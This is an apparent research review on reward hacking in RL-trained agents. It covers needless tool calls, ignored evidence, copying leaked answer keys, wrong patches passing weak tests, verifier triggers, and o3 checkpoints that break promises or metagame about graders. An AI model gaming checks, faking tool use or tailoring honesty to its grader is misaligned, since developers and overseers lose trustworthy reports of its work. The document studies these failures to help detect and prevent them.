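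The two tasks differ in how much the agent improved. Searching helped a lot on factual questions, so the update strongly reinforced it, along with the cue that was present every time. Python apparently made little difference to the mathematics problems, so training did little to reinforce its use or any link to a cue. If this explanation is right, an agent could be highly competent with a tool and still not learn to depend on new cues, as long as training had stopped strengthening its use of that tool. An experimenter could test this by introducing the cue only after the agent had finished learning to search.

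Each run also used a single random seed, which leaves the size of the effect more uncertain than its existence. The effect appeared with three search-related cues in three separate runs, but its size varied from 7.7 to 39.2 points. The model was small, and the cues were far more regular than most features of real prompts. The results show that final-answer training can produce cue-driven searches, but not how often it does so in ordinary training.

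### Penalising needless calls

The remedy in the same study is a *tool-necessity reward*. A judge, GPT-5 Nano, sees the question, the name of the tool and what the agent typed into it. It then decides whether a competent model could answer correctly without the tool. The total reward is

1 for a correct answer (0 for a wrong one) − 0.5 × number of calls judged needless.

A correct answer to the remainder question with no search now earns 1, and the same answer after a pointless search earns 0.5. With this reward, the cue raised searching on mathematics problems by at most 0.3 points. Accuracy on GSM8K recovered from 81.6% to 91.8% with the answer-tag instruction, but fell from 93.4% to 89.2% without it.

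But Yang and colleagues report these results only for mathematics, where the right number of web searches is zero. An agent that had stopped searching entirely would produce the same figures. Determining whether the penalty also reduces useful searches would require the agent's accuracy and search rate on factual questions.

The answer depends on the judge's mistakes. If it overlooks a needless call, the agent loses nothing and the shortcut survives. This could happen systematically if the judge reads the cue as well and takes it for a sign that the question needs a search. If the judge condemns a useful call, the reward discourages gathering evidence. Let s be the agent's success rate when it makes k useful calls, c its success rate without them, and e the fraction of useful calls that the judge wrongly condemns. On average, calling the tool pays only if

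s − c > 0.5 × k × e.

Suppose searching raises the chance of a correct answer from 25% to 55%. For questions that take one search, the judge can penalise up to 60% of useful calls before training begins to favour not searching. The limit falls to 20% for questions that take three searches. If the judge penalises all three, a correct answer earns −0.5, which is less than the 0 for a wrong answer given without searching.

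The definition of a needless call causes some errors even if the judge applies it perfectly. A call counts as needless if a competent model could have answered without it, but a small agent may have to look up facts that a larger model remembers. The judge's instructions also count double-checking as needless, so an agent that works out an answer of 14 and then confirms it with a few lines of Python loses half its reward.

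Rewarding tool use carries the opposite risk, that an agent will make needless calls to collect the reward. Jiang and colleagues reward relevant searches but cap the total so that an agent can't gain from making extra ones. OpenAI found a version of this problem in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The company traced this to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) classes it as deceptive behaviour, under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

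Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often this happened in GPT-5.4. An automated grader found it in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns in a filtered sample of ChatGPT conversations, or about one turn in 2,800. Before seeing that result, they forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 by replaying older conversations with the new model. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the replayed conversations and the real environment, where tools can behave differently. Because the faulty reward directly rewarded tool use, these figures are weak evidence of how often final-answer rewards produce such habits.

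### Evidence the agent doesn't use

An agent may also search when it should and then ignore what it finds. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this *tool-call hacking*. The agent earns a high reward by making well-formed calls and giving correct answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. The term also covers agents that fall back on one tool or a fixed pattern of calls whatever the question. The paper studies only retrieval tools, because a document can go unread without anyone noticing, whereas a program that returns the wrong number usually leaves a visible error.

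In their method, every document or passage a tool returns has an identifier. Before reasoning further, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, list the identifiers of the ones it relies on. Training combines three equally weighted rewards.

The citation reward depends on the form of these statements. A step earns +1 if the agent follows the required format, cites something when it has said the results were helpful, and uses only identifiers that exist. Otherwise the step earns −1.

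The sensitivity reward tests whether the helpfulness rating depends on the evidence. If the agent rated the results as helpful, the training system replaces the passages it cited with unrelated text and recalculates the probability of a "yes". A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.7. If the agent rated them as unhelpful, the system inserts a made-up passage that looks relevant, and a larger rise in the probability gives a larger reward. To save compute, the main experiments test one step in each attempt.

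The answer reward is a mixture:

α × (support from the cited evidence) + (1 − α) × (correctness).

A judge scores both parts from 0 to 1. The weight α starts high and falls as the agent's accuracy improves, so the reward depends mainly on following the evidence early in training and mainly on being correct later. With α at 0.8, a wrong answer that follows from the cited passages receives 0.8, and a correct answer without support from them receives 0.2. When α has fallen to 0.2, these rewards are reversed.

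None of these rewards directly tests whether the answer depends on the evidence. An agent could remember the answer, recognise which passages agree with it, rate and cite them correctly, and earn all three rewards. The sensitivity reward comes closest, but it tests how changing the evidence affects only the helpfulness rating, not the answer.

Ma and colleagues first trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate demonstrations from GPT-5, then trained it with these rewards. They also trained an existing research agent, DeepResearcher, with the same tools but rewards only for format and correct answers. On seven question-answering benchmarks, a judge marked 4.2 to 10.6 percentage points more of the Proof-of-Use agent's answers as correct than DeepResearcher's. Imitation alone did much worse, so the demonstrations can't fully explain the result. They may still have contributed, since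 Ma and colleagues don't report results for an agent trained on the same demonstrations and then rewarded only for correct answers.

The Proof-of-Use agent's score also dropped less when the researchers added a tool that was irrelevant to a set of biomedical questions. It fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8. Training became unstable and often collapsed in the later stages when the researchers removed the reward for answers that the evidence supports.

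The evidence that ordinary training causes tool-call hacking is weaker. With the larger set of tools, DeepResearcher made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens pages, which Ma and colleagues see as a collapse. This suggests that the agent was relying on short search snippets, but an agent can use one tool most of the time and still read what it returns.

In a more telling test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of the tool's results with the word "content". DeepResearcher continued as if it had found the information it needed, while the Proof-of-Use agent noted that there was no relevant information and tried another tool. They describe this contrast as consistent across questions, but they give one example and don't report how often it occurred.

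### How often do search agents ignore what they find?

In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent's correct answers depended on the text it retrieved. They took questions that the agent had answered correctly after searching, altered the answer in the retrieved text, and checked whether the agent's answer changed. For example, if the altered text names a different author but the agent still gives the original one, it probably didn't get the name from the text.

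These are their results for seven-billion-parameter agents on Natural Questions. The figures for the trained agents are averages over four runs.

| Agent | Kept its answer after the fact changed | Searches per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prompted to search | 6.1% | 2.17 | 35.2% |
| Search-R1 method | 4.6% | 3.09 | 41.7% |
| Search-G1 method | 2.8% | 1.86 | 51.2% |

The Search-R1 method is close to pure final-answer training, although this version added a bonus for answering without a search. Training made the agent less likely to ignore the evidence. The same happened with a smaller model and on a second benchmark, where the rate of ignoring evidence was between 5% and 6% after training. This counts against the idea that final-answer rewards generally teach search agents to ignore what they retrieve.

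The rewards increased searching by almost one search per question. Some of the extra searches presumably helped, since accuracy also rose. But the Search-G1 agent was more accurate with far fewer, so many were probably unnecessary.

If agents rarely keep the original answer in the fact-replacement test, they usually defer to documents, but they may not have needed them. An agent that already knows the answer may still change it when a document contradicts it. Cheng and colleagues found that the untrained seven-billion-parameter model could answer 21% of these questions without searching. Keeping the original answer isn't always a fault either, because another passage may still state the true fact.

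Their own method tries to separate the two issues of whether the agent needed to search and whether it used the results. It trains two small detectors on the model's internal activity. One estimates b, the chance that the agent can answer the question without searching. The other estimates d, the chance that its answer would change if the retrieved text were missing. Correct answers then earn

1 + λ × d × (1 − b) − η × c after searching, or 1 + α × b without searching,

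where c is 1 if the agent searched more than once and 0 otherwise, and λ, η and α set the size of each adjustment. Wrong answers always earn less than correct ones.

In an example where λ and α are both 0.5, an agent can either search once and rely on the result (d = 0.9) or answer directly. If it had only a 10% chance of already knowing the answer, searching earns 1.41 and a correct direct answer earns 1.05. If it had a 90% chance, searching earns 1.05 and a correct direct answer earns 1.45. Unlike the judge in *Spurious Tool Use*, this reward measures necessity by what the particular agent knows.

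The detectors go out of date as the agent learns. Cheng and colleagues scored them by how often they rank a positive case above a negative one, where 50% is chance. By the 150th update, detectors left unchanged had fallen to 61% for reliance on evidence and 50% for the need to search. Detectors refitted every 25 updates scored 89% and 80%.

Search-G1's advantage over other methods is less clear when people check the answers. On 600 common questions, the Search-G1 agent gave a correct answer with supporting evidence 36.0% of the time, compared with 35.5% for an agent trained with GPT-5 as a judge. Cheng and colleagues also used the fact-replacement test when choosing their settings, which may favour their method on that test. These results all come from short factual questions, small models and a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

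### Finding the answer key

An agent searching the open web can pass tests of whether it uses evidence without doing the research that the question was meant to require. If it finds a page with the question and its answer, it can copy the answer and cite the page. The answer then depends entirely on what the agent retrieved, so the shortcut passes these tests.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for such cases on six medical benchmarks. Most of their tests used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent whose searches they could inspect. The agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older collection of exam questions, and about 3% of those in MedQA, which is drawn from US medical licensing exams.

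When the agent found the answer to a question, it usually adopted it quickly. On MedQA, its provisional answers were right 7.7% of the time just before it found the answer and 89.7% just after. The first figure is artificially low because the researchers counted turns with no provisional answer as wrong. Finding only the benchmark's name, or the question without its answer, didn't reliably help.

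Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. But its accuracy was 99% with web search and 97% without it, so it didn't need most of the leaked answers.

Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions. That estimate may be too high, because the agent found an explicit answer for only three of those questions, and those answers could add at most two percentage points.

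Developers have begun to correct their own scores for this. The AI company Anthropic flagged 11 problems that a multi-agent version of Claude Opus 4.6 had solved in unintended ways on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. With the leaked answers removed, the system still solved eight of the 11 problems, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had 11 flagged problems, and it still solved five.

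These tests all used finished agents, so they don't show whether training made the agents more likely to look for answer keys. The risk is greatest when developers train agents with open web access on public questions. Copying from a key would then succeed almost every time, while honest research sometimes fails, so a final-answer reward would favour copying.

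## Answers that pass an incomplete check

A verifier can reward wrong answers as well as correct ones copied from an answer key, because it tests only what its author thought to include. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) lists some ordinary mistakes, such as a mathematics checker that takes the first number in a response as the answer, or a code checker that treats printed text as proof that a program works. On the remainder question, where the correct answer is 14, the mathematics checker would give full marks to "It isn't 14, it's 3."

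In experiments, rewarding wrong answers that the verifier accepts has ruined a model, taught it a shortcut, or made almost no difference. The outcome seems to depend more on whether the agent can produce these errors at will than on how often the verifier is wrong.

### How often tests accept wrong code

Many coding agents train on real bugs. The agent reads a bug report, edits the program and earns a reward if the program then passes a set of tests. The developer who fixed the bug usually wrote those tests to confirm that fix, so they may not catch an incorrect one. In one training task, the agent has to write a function that inverts black-and-white images. The only test that decides the reward calls the function but doesn't check the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged earns the full reward.

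In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 17,861 coding tasks that had passed the standard validation, which confirms that the tests fail before the reference fix and pass after it. A language model wrote plausible wrong patches for the tasks and ran them through the scoring program. On 5,351 tasks, or 30%, a wrong patch earned the full reward. On another 17.6%, the tests rejected a correct patch because it differed from the reference fix.

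Such rates depend on which model is used to look for gaps. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs, and compared how each accepted patch and the reference fix behaved. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, 22.4% of the tasks accepted one that behaved differently from the reference, compared with 57.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some of these differences may be unimportant, since the patch differed on an input mentioned in the bug report for only 8.2% of tasks with Sonnet 4 and 21.8% with Sonnet 5.5.

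Those models were trying to fool the tests. Rajan also examined 873 trajectories that developers had kept as training examples for a coding agent because they passed the tests. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes, or between 6.4% and 10.5% depending on how Rajan combined the verdicts of two reviewers. No person checked these verdicts. Among the patches judged wrong, one made an exception for the exact case the test checked, and another recognised the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table.

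### The renaming test

The train puzzles from Helff and colleagues have a similar gap, because a simple verifier accepts a list of the eastbound trains in place of a rule. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The models write their answers in a logic-programming language, where the intended rule looks like this:

eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).

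Under the rule, a train T is eastbound if it has a red car C. A model can instead write "eastbound(train0)", which only names the train.

Helff and colleagues separate the two with a renaming test, which they call isomorphic perturbation testing. They keep the model's answer but rename every train and car in the puzzle, leaving colours and other attributes alone. If train0 becomes t1, it still has a red car, so the rule still works, but the list fails because it names train0. An answer that passes with the original names and fails with the new ones counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the final answer, so it works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

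The renaming test also catches lists written as rules. GPT-5 once wrote that a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or one of several other cars identified by name, and this rule fails after renaming. The test may still miss some shortcuts, because it can't catch a list that picks out each train by its attributes, such as "has a red car, or has a short blue car, or…".

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The table gives the shortcut counts for the models they classify as trained with RLVR. The last column gives the share of hard puzzles for which the model found a rule that still held after renaming.

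| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

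Of the 500 shortcuts, 459 were on medium or hard puzzles. But GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the OpenAI models, produced 368 of them, so the totals mostly reflect that model's behavior.

GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts as its reasoning effort increased, with none at low effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use the extra computation to find and exploit gaps in the check. That can be only part of the explanation, because the extra effort also produced more real solutions. On the hard puzzles, going from low to high effort added about 90 real rules and 59 shortcuts. Failure alone also doesn't make a model list trains, since GPT-5 mini failed about 230 hard puzzles at low effort without doing so.

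### Does RLVR cause the shortcut?

Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in the eight models they classify as trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. They conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR.

The comparison doesn't establish this. Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and the two groups also differ in age, size and how much they reason before answering. Two OLMo models known to have been trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts. Three of the models counted as having no RLVR belong to the Ministral 3 family. That classification is hard to reconcile with their developers' report, *Ministral 3* (2026), which describes using GRPO on mathematics and code questions with collected answers. Only about half of these three models' answers were valid code, so they had fewer chances to pass either check.

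The two larger OLMo models make a closer comparison, because OLMo 3.1 had the same kind of training as OLMo 3 but more of it. OLMo 3.1 took 13 shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles, while OLMo 3 took none. The effect is small and comes from a single pair of models.

A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues provides much better evidence. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on the puzzles for about 500 updates. The runs differed only in whether the verifier used the original names or new ones. In the run with the original names, the training reward and the score after renaming rose together until about update 250. The reward then kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run with new names, the gap stayed near zero.

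In this experiment, the incomplete check caused the shortcut, and closing the gap in the check prevented it. The experiment used only one small model and one benchmark, with one run per verifier. It shows that RLVR can teach a model to list trains, but not that GPT-5 nano learned to do it this way.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Zhang (2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*) ran a similar comparison on ordinary code and got a very different result. MBPP contains short Python exercises with about three tests each, and a companion project, MBPP+, adds about 105 more per exercise. Zhang trained one set of models to pass the original tests and another to pass the extra ones, using the same 250 exercises. The first experiment used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 400 GRPO updates and five runs per test suite. Zhang then repeated it with DeepSeek and Llama models of about the same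 size. Zhang preregistered the main analyses before collecting the data.

The Qwen models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the others. On new exercises scored with the extra tests, they were 0.20 points behind (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). In all three model families, the upper bound on the average difference was below 1.5 points, the limit Zhang had set in advance.

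But training raised the Qwen models' scores on new exercises by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the benchmark. Zhang's upper bound on the harm from the weak tests is 0.75 points, so those tests could still have reduced the models' potential gain by about a third.

Roughly 15% of the programs rewarded for passing the original tests failed the extra tests. Most of these failures came from 77 exercises that Zhang had flagged before training by checking samples from the untrained model. On those exercises, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

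A program that fails the extra tests isn't always wrong, since those tests have errors too. Zhang therefore classified all 2,821 such programs from the Qwen runs and found that 47.57% were wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). The rest failed for other reasons, such as an extra test that rejected correct code or used an input the exercise ruled out. The figures for the DeepSeek and Llama models were 45.37% and 62.78%. These shares depend on the rules for deciding when a failure isn't the program's fault, and as Zhang revised those rules, the Qwen figure fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48%.

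The models had plenty of opportunity to learn from these errors. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so only programs that failed them received positive advantage. Yet the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. When Zhang doubled the training to 800 updates for the DeepSeek and Llama models, the share still didn't grow, although the Llama test could easily have missed a modest increase.

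The models made the same errors before training. Zhang picked 11 exercises that kept producing false positives and sampled programs from the untrained models. On nine of the exercises, the typical wrong output made up at least as large a share of the false positives as it did after training, as the filter model predicts. The models also didn't converge on a single trick. On the exercise that produced the most false positives over time, Zhang found 55 truly wrong programs, all different.

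### Stronger tests for a coding agent

Weak tests may do more harm when agents are larger and tasks are longer. Liu and colleagues took 4,889 of the tasks whose tests had accepted a wrong patch and used a language model to strengthen the tests. They trained two four-billion-parameter Qwen agents on these tasks, one with the original tests and one with the strengthened tests.

After 200 updates, the agent trained with stronger tests solved 59.1% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The agent trained with weaker tests never solved more than 55.5%, even after 350 updates, although it appeared to be doing better in training. By update 250, it had passed all eight attempts on 40.9% of its training tasks, compared with 29.0% for the agent with stronger tests.

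Liu and colleagues' tests let wrong answers through much more easily than Zhang's. Liu and colleagues chose every task for its weak tests, while Zhang flagged fewer than a third of the exercises as having them. Liu and colleagues' agent also learned far more during training, so it had larger gains to lose.

The weak tests may have done harm even if they taught the agent no shortcuts. The system stops giving an agent a task once it counts as mastered, so weak tests could have removed tasks that the agent hadn't really learned to solve, leaving it with less useful practice. Liu and colleagues didn't identify which shortcuts the agents used, and most of their comparisons use a single run for each setting.

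### Random errors

A simple calculation explains why training can survive many of a verifier's mistakes. Suppose the verifier accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and rejects a fraction m of correct ones, choosing at random each time. A correct answer then earns 1 − m on average, and a wrong one earns f. The difference is

J = 1 − m − f.

GRPO subtracts the average reward, so the direction of learning depends only on J, the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If it accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, J is 0.5, and the signal still favours correct answers but is half as strong as with a perfect verifier. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the signal's size further. At J = 0, the agent learns nothing, and below 0, training favours wrong answers.

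In their survey, Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning, as this calculation suggests. In one experiment they review, the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which lowers J to 0.2. A Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct.

There are exceptions. In the same study, a Llama model collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards on only 30% of the questions. In another study, which used a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Errors that only slow learning can still leave a model permanently worse if training stops before it catches up.

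### Errors with a trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random checking errors with errors that a model can learn to trigger. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could add one kind of error to the check at a time and still measure true accuracy.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
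|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two keywords had such different effects because each came with a different kind of answer. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of a normal solution. It got better at arithmetic for a while, but once nearly every attempt earned the reward, the reward gave it nothing more to learn from. A model rewarded for "python" wrote code, made up the output and gave that as its answer. For the sum above, it answered about −33.05 instead of 79.637.

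Egashira and colleagues measure this with "conditional advantage", the average advantage, under a correct verifier, of the starting model's attempts that contain the trigger. A negative value means attempts with the trigger are worse than usual. They then trained OLMo separately on each of 51 three-word triggers, including these four.

| Rewarded phrase | Share of attempts before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
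|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

"Reason step by" and "Let me verify" were about equally strong signs of a bad solution, but only "reason step by", the more common phrase, was disastrous. The model learned to repeat its instructions, which contain that phrase, and stopped giving answers. "Let me verify" was rare enough that the model learned to do the arithmetic before the phrase could spread. The last two phrases tended to appear in good solutions, so they spread along with correct arithmetic until the reward no longer provided any information.

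A model can't exploit a trigger it never produces. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with an instruction-tuned model, it never wrote "python" and learned as if the verifier had been correct.

How much the trigger word disrupts training also depends on how often the verifier rewards it. When the verifier rewarded "python" only 80% of the time, training slowed considerably but didn't fully collapse. The Qwen model's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 updates. When the verifier rewarded the word 50% of the time, neither model exploited it, and both learned almost normally.

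The rule for competing strategies suggests why. Doing the arithmetic can never do better than using a trigger that always works. If the trigger works half the time, arithmetic does better once the model gets more than half of its sums right. If the trigger works 80% of the time, the model has to get more than 80% of its sums right, which the Qwen model only just managed even with a perfect verifier.

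A verifier's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. A verifier that accepts half of all wrong answers at random would do badly in an audit, but it did little harm here. Egashira and colleagues also tested a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. It made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted near misses on both sides, but it led to worse results.

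### Why some false positives spread

Gupta and Joshi use this distinction to reconcile Helff's result with Zhang's. They conclude that errors cause plateaus or collapse when an agent can learn to trigger them, but do limited or gradual damage when they are tied to particular questions and the agent can't trigger them on others.

Listing the trains passes the check on every puzzle, so each success makes the agent more likely to do it on the next one. But a wrong Python program usually passes the tests for only one exercise. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in their multiplication experiment. Their condition for when a wrong answer spreads does not include the verifier's false-positive rate.

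Liu and colleagues found an extreme example of a shortcut that works on almost every task. Many of their coding tasks came with the project's full version history, including the later fix. When they left this history in place, a nine-billion-parameter agent learned to look there. The share of attempts in which it ran a command that could reveal later changes rose from about 5% at update 10 to 99% by update 200. A copied fix is correct, so accepting it isn't a false positive, and better tests wouldn't catch it.

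Gupta and Joshi describe similar collapses when a language model acts as the verifier. In one case, 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct. In another, five of ten runs on a mathematics dataset collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The other five used the same model and judge, so whether a model finds an output that the judge wrongly accepts can depend on chance.

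Liu and colleagues' result with stronger tests doesn't fully fit this account. Their original tests, much like Zhang's, had different gaps on different tasks, yet strengthening them helped. The agent may have learned a more general habit that would satisfy many weak test suites, such as fixing only the case described in the bug report. Or the weak tests may have led to tasks being removed from training too early. A developer could distinguish between these explanations by keeping every task in training and checking whether the benefit of stronger tests disappears.

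Exploitable errors are also easier to identify after a model has exploited them. Developers can calculate the trigger's initial frequency and conditional advantage in advance only if they already know the trigger and can score a sample of attempts correctly. The evidence also comes mostly from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

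## Whether shortcuts carry over to new tasks

The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment, which the models already produced before training, passed the tests for one exercise but were useless on the next. Other shortcuts may carry over. Suppose a coding agent earns rewards by marking difficult tests so that the testing software skips them. It may have learned only that habit, which can't help with a question that has no tests. Or it may have learned to work out what its *grader* (the program or model that scores it) checks, and to supply that. The second skill could earn rewards on almost any task.

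*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. An agent can reward hack without reward-seeking, for example by skipping tests out of habit without representing a grader. A reward-seeking agent will do honest work as long as it expects the grader to reward honest work, but it may stop when it expects the grader to reward something else, or expects no grading.

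### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Some models seek reward openly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study, describes a researcher asking a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But such prompts are a poor general test, because capable models often recognise them as tests and give the answer the testers seem to want.

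Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning. They generated thousands of articles, memos and textbook passages that treated a false claim as fact. One copy of a model trained on documents in which OpenAI's code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models responded, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both then did the same coding tasks, and the researchers calculated

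grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops.

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The test only works if the two preferences conflict. In early trials, the documents gave only one party's preference, and the models inferred that the other parties shared it, so a model that wrote comprehensions might have been trying to please its users.

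To check the method, the researchers trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing version slightly favoring the grader. The researchers attribute this error to weak training of that version, which had leaned toward the grader before this training.

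They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack. These models had practised coding tasks with final-answer rewards and learned to edit the test files. For comprehensions, the average grader gap rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the hacking version. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose only from 2 to 15. The fine-tuning documents never mentioned editing tests, so models that had learned to do so had also become more responsive to their grader's coding preferences. The comparison doesn't establish that learning to edit tests caused this, because reinforcement learning on the same tasks with the test files locked might also have widened the gap.

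### Later versions of o3 followed the grader more

The same researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) from a single reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve o3's capabilities. The checkpoints had received no safety training. The researchers made 36 fine-tuned copies of each, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the grader opposed. Conflicts between the other parties changed the models' behaviour much less. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed documents better, those gaps should have grown too.

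The rise was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on a set of longer programming exercises. Højmark and colleagues don't know why. The longer exercises may elicit less reward-seeking, or the models may have recalled the documents less often.

Quotation marks and loops are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty. In one test, an agent had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool it needed to finish its coding task. The table shows how often the agent broke that promise.

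| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before any fine-tuning, so that figure is not evidence that the documents taught it to lie. Its behavior changed much more after fine-tuning on documents in which the grader rewards honesty, and it then kept its word more reliably than the early checkpoint. Its honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. A second test, in which an agent has a reason to falsify regulatory reports, gave the same pattern.

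These results all come from one training run, mostly on short tasks. The model also had no safety training, so the results are limited evidence about models that people use.

### Reasoning about the grader during training

OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines what the model wrote during the same run. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. For example, an agent that falsifies a report is metagaming if it wonders which keywords the scoring program looks for, whether or not such a program exists.

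The run included no alignment tasks, but over its course the share of attempts at alignment tests in which the model mentioned that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, that share stayed at zero, but other kinds of metagaming increased. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the change, because metagaming increased steadily on the report-falsification test while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

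This reasoning apparently didn't require many successful hacks, since the rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low across the training tasks. Earning rewards legitimately could therefore make a model preoccupied with its grader, and fixing every gap in the verifier might not prevent this. More metagaming also didn't reliably mean more misconduct. In one scenario, where a model has to report to a safety board on its own desire for power, misaligned actions were about as common at the end of the run as at the start.

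By the time OpenAI released o3, after safety training, metagaming had fallen on some tests but risen on another. On the report-falsification test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of attempts and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On a test of whether the model deliberately underperforms to avoid restrictions, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. Even the large drop on the first test is hard to interpret, because the model may have stopped writing about the grader while still taking it into account. Metagaming was far rarer in ordinary use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model turns they sampled from ChatGPT.

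Newer models can track the grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the training reward fell, which is good evidence that the model was using that representation to earn reward.

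### Why varied training might favour pleasing the grader

Training on varied tasks usually discourages narrow shortcuts. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the cue-driven searches disappeared once enough mathematics problems carried the cue. But working out what the grader will reward can help an agent on every task, so adding tasks won't necessarily expose this strategy. An agent that predicts the grader correctly receives the same reward as one that shares its developer's aims, so the training update doesn't distinguish between them.

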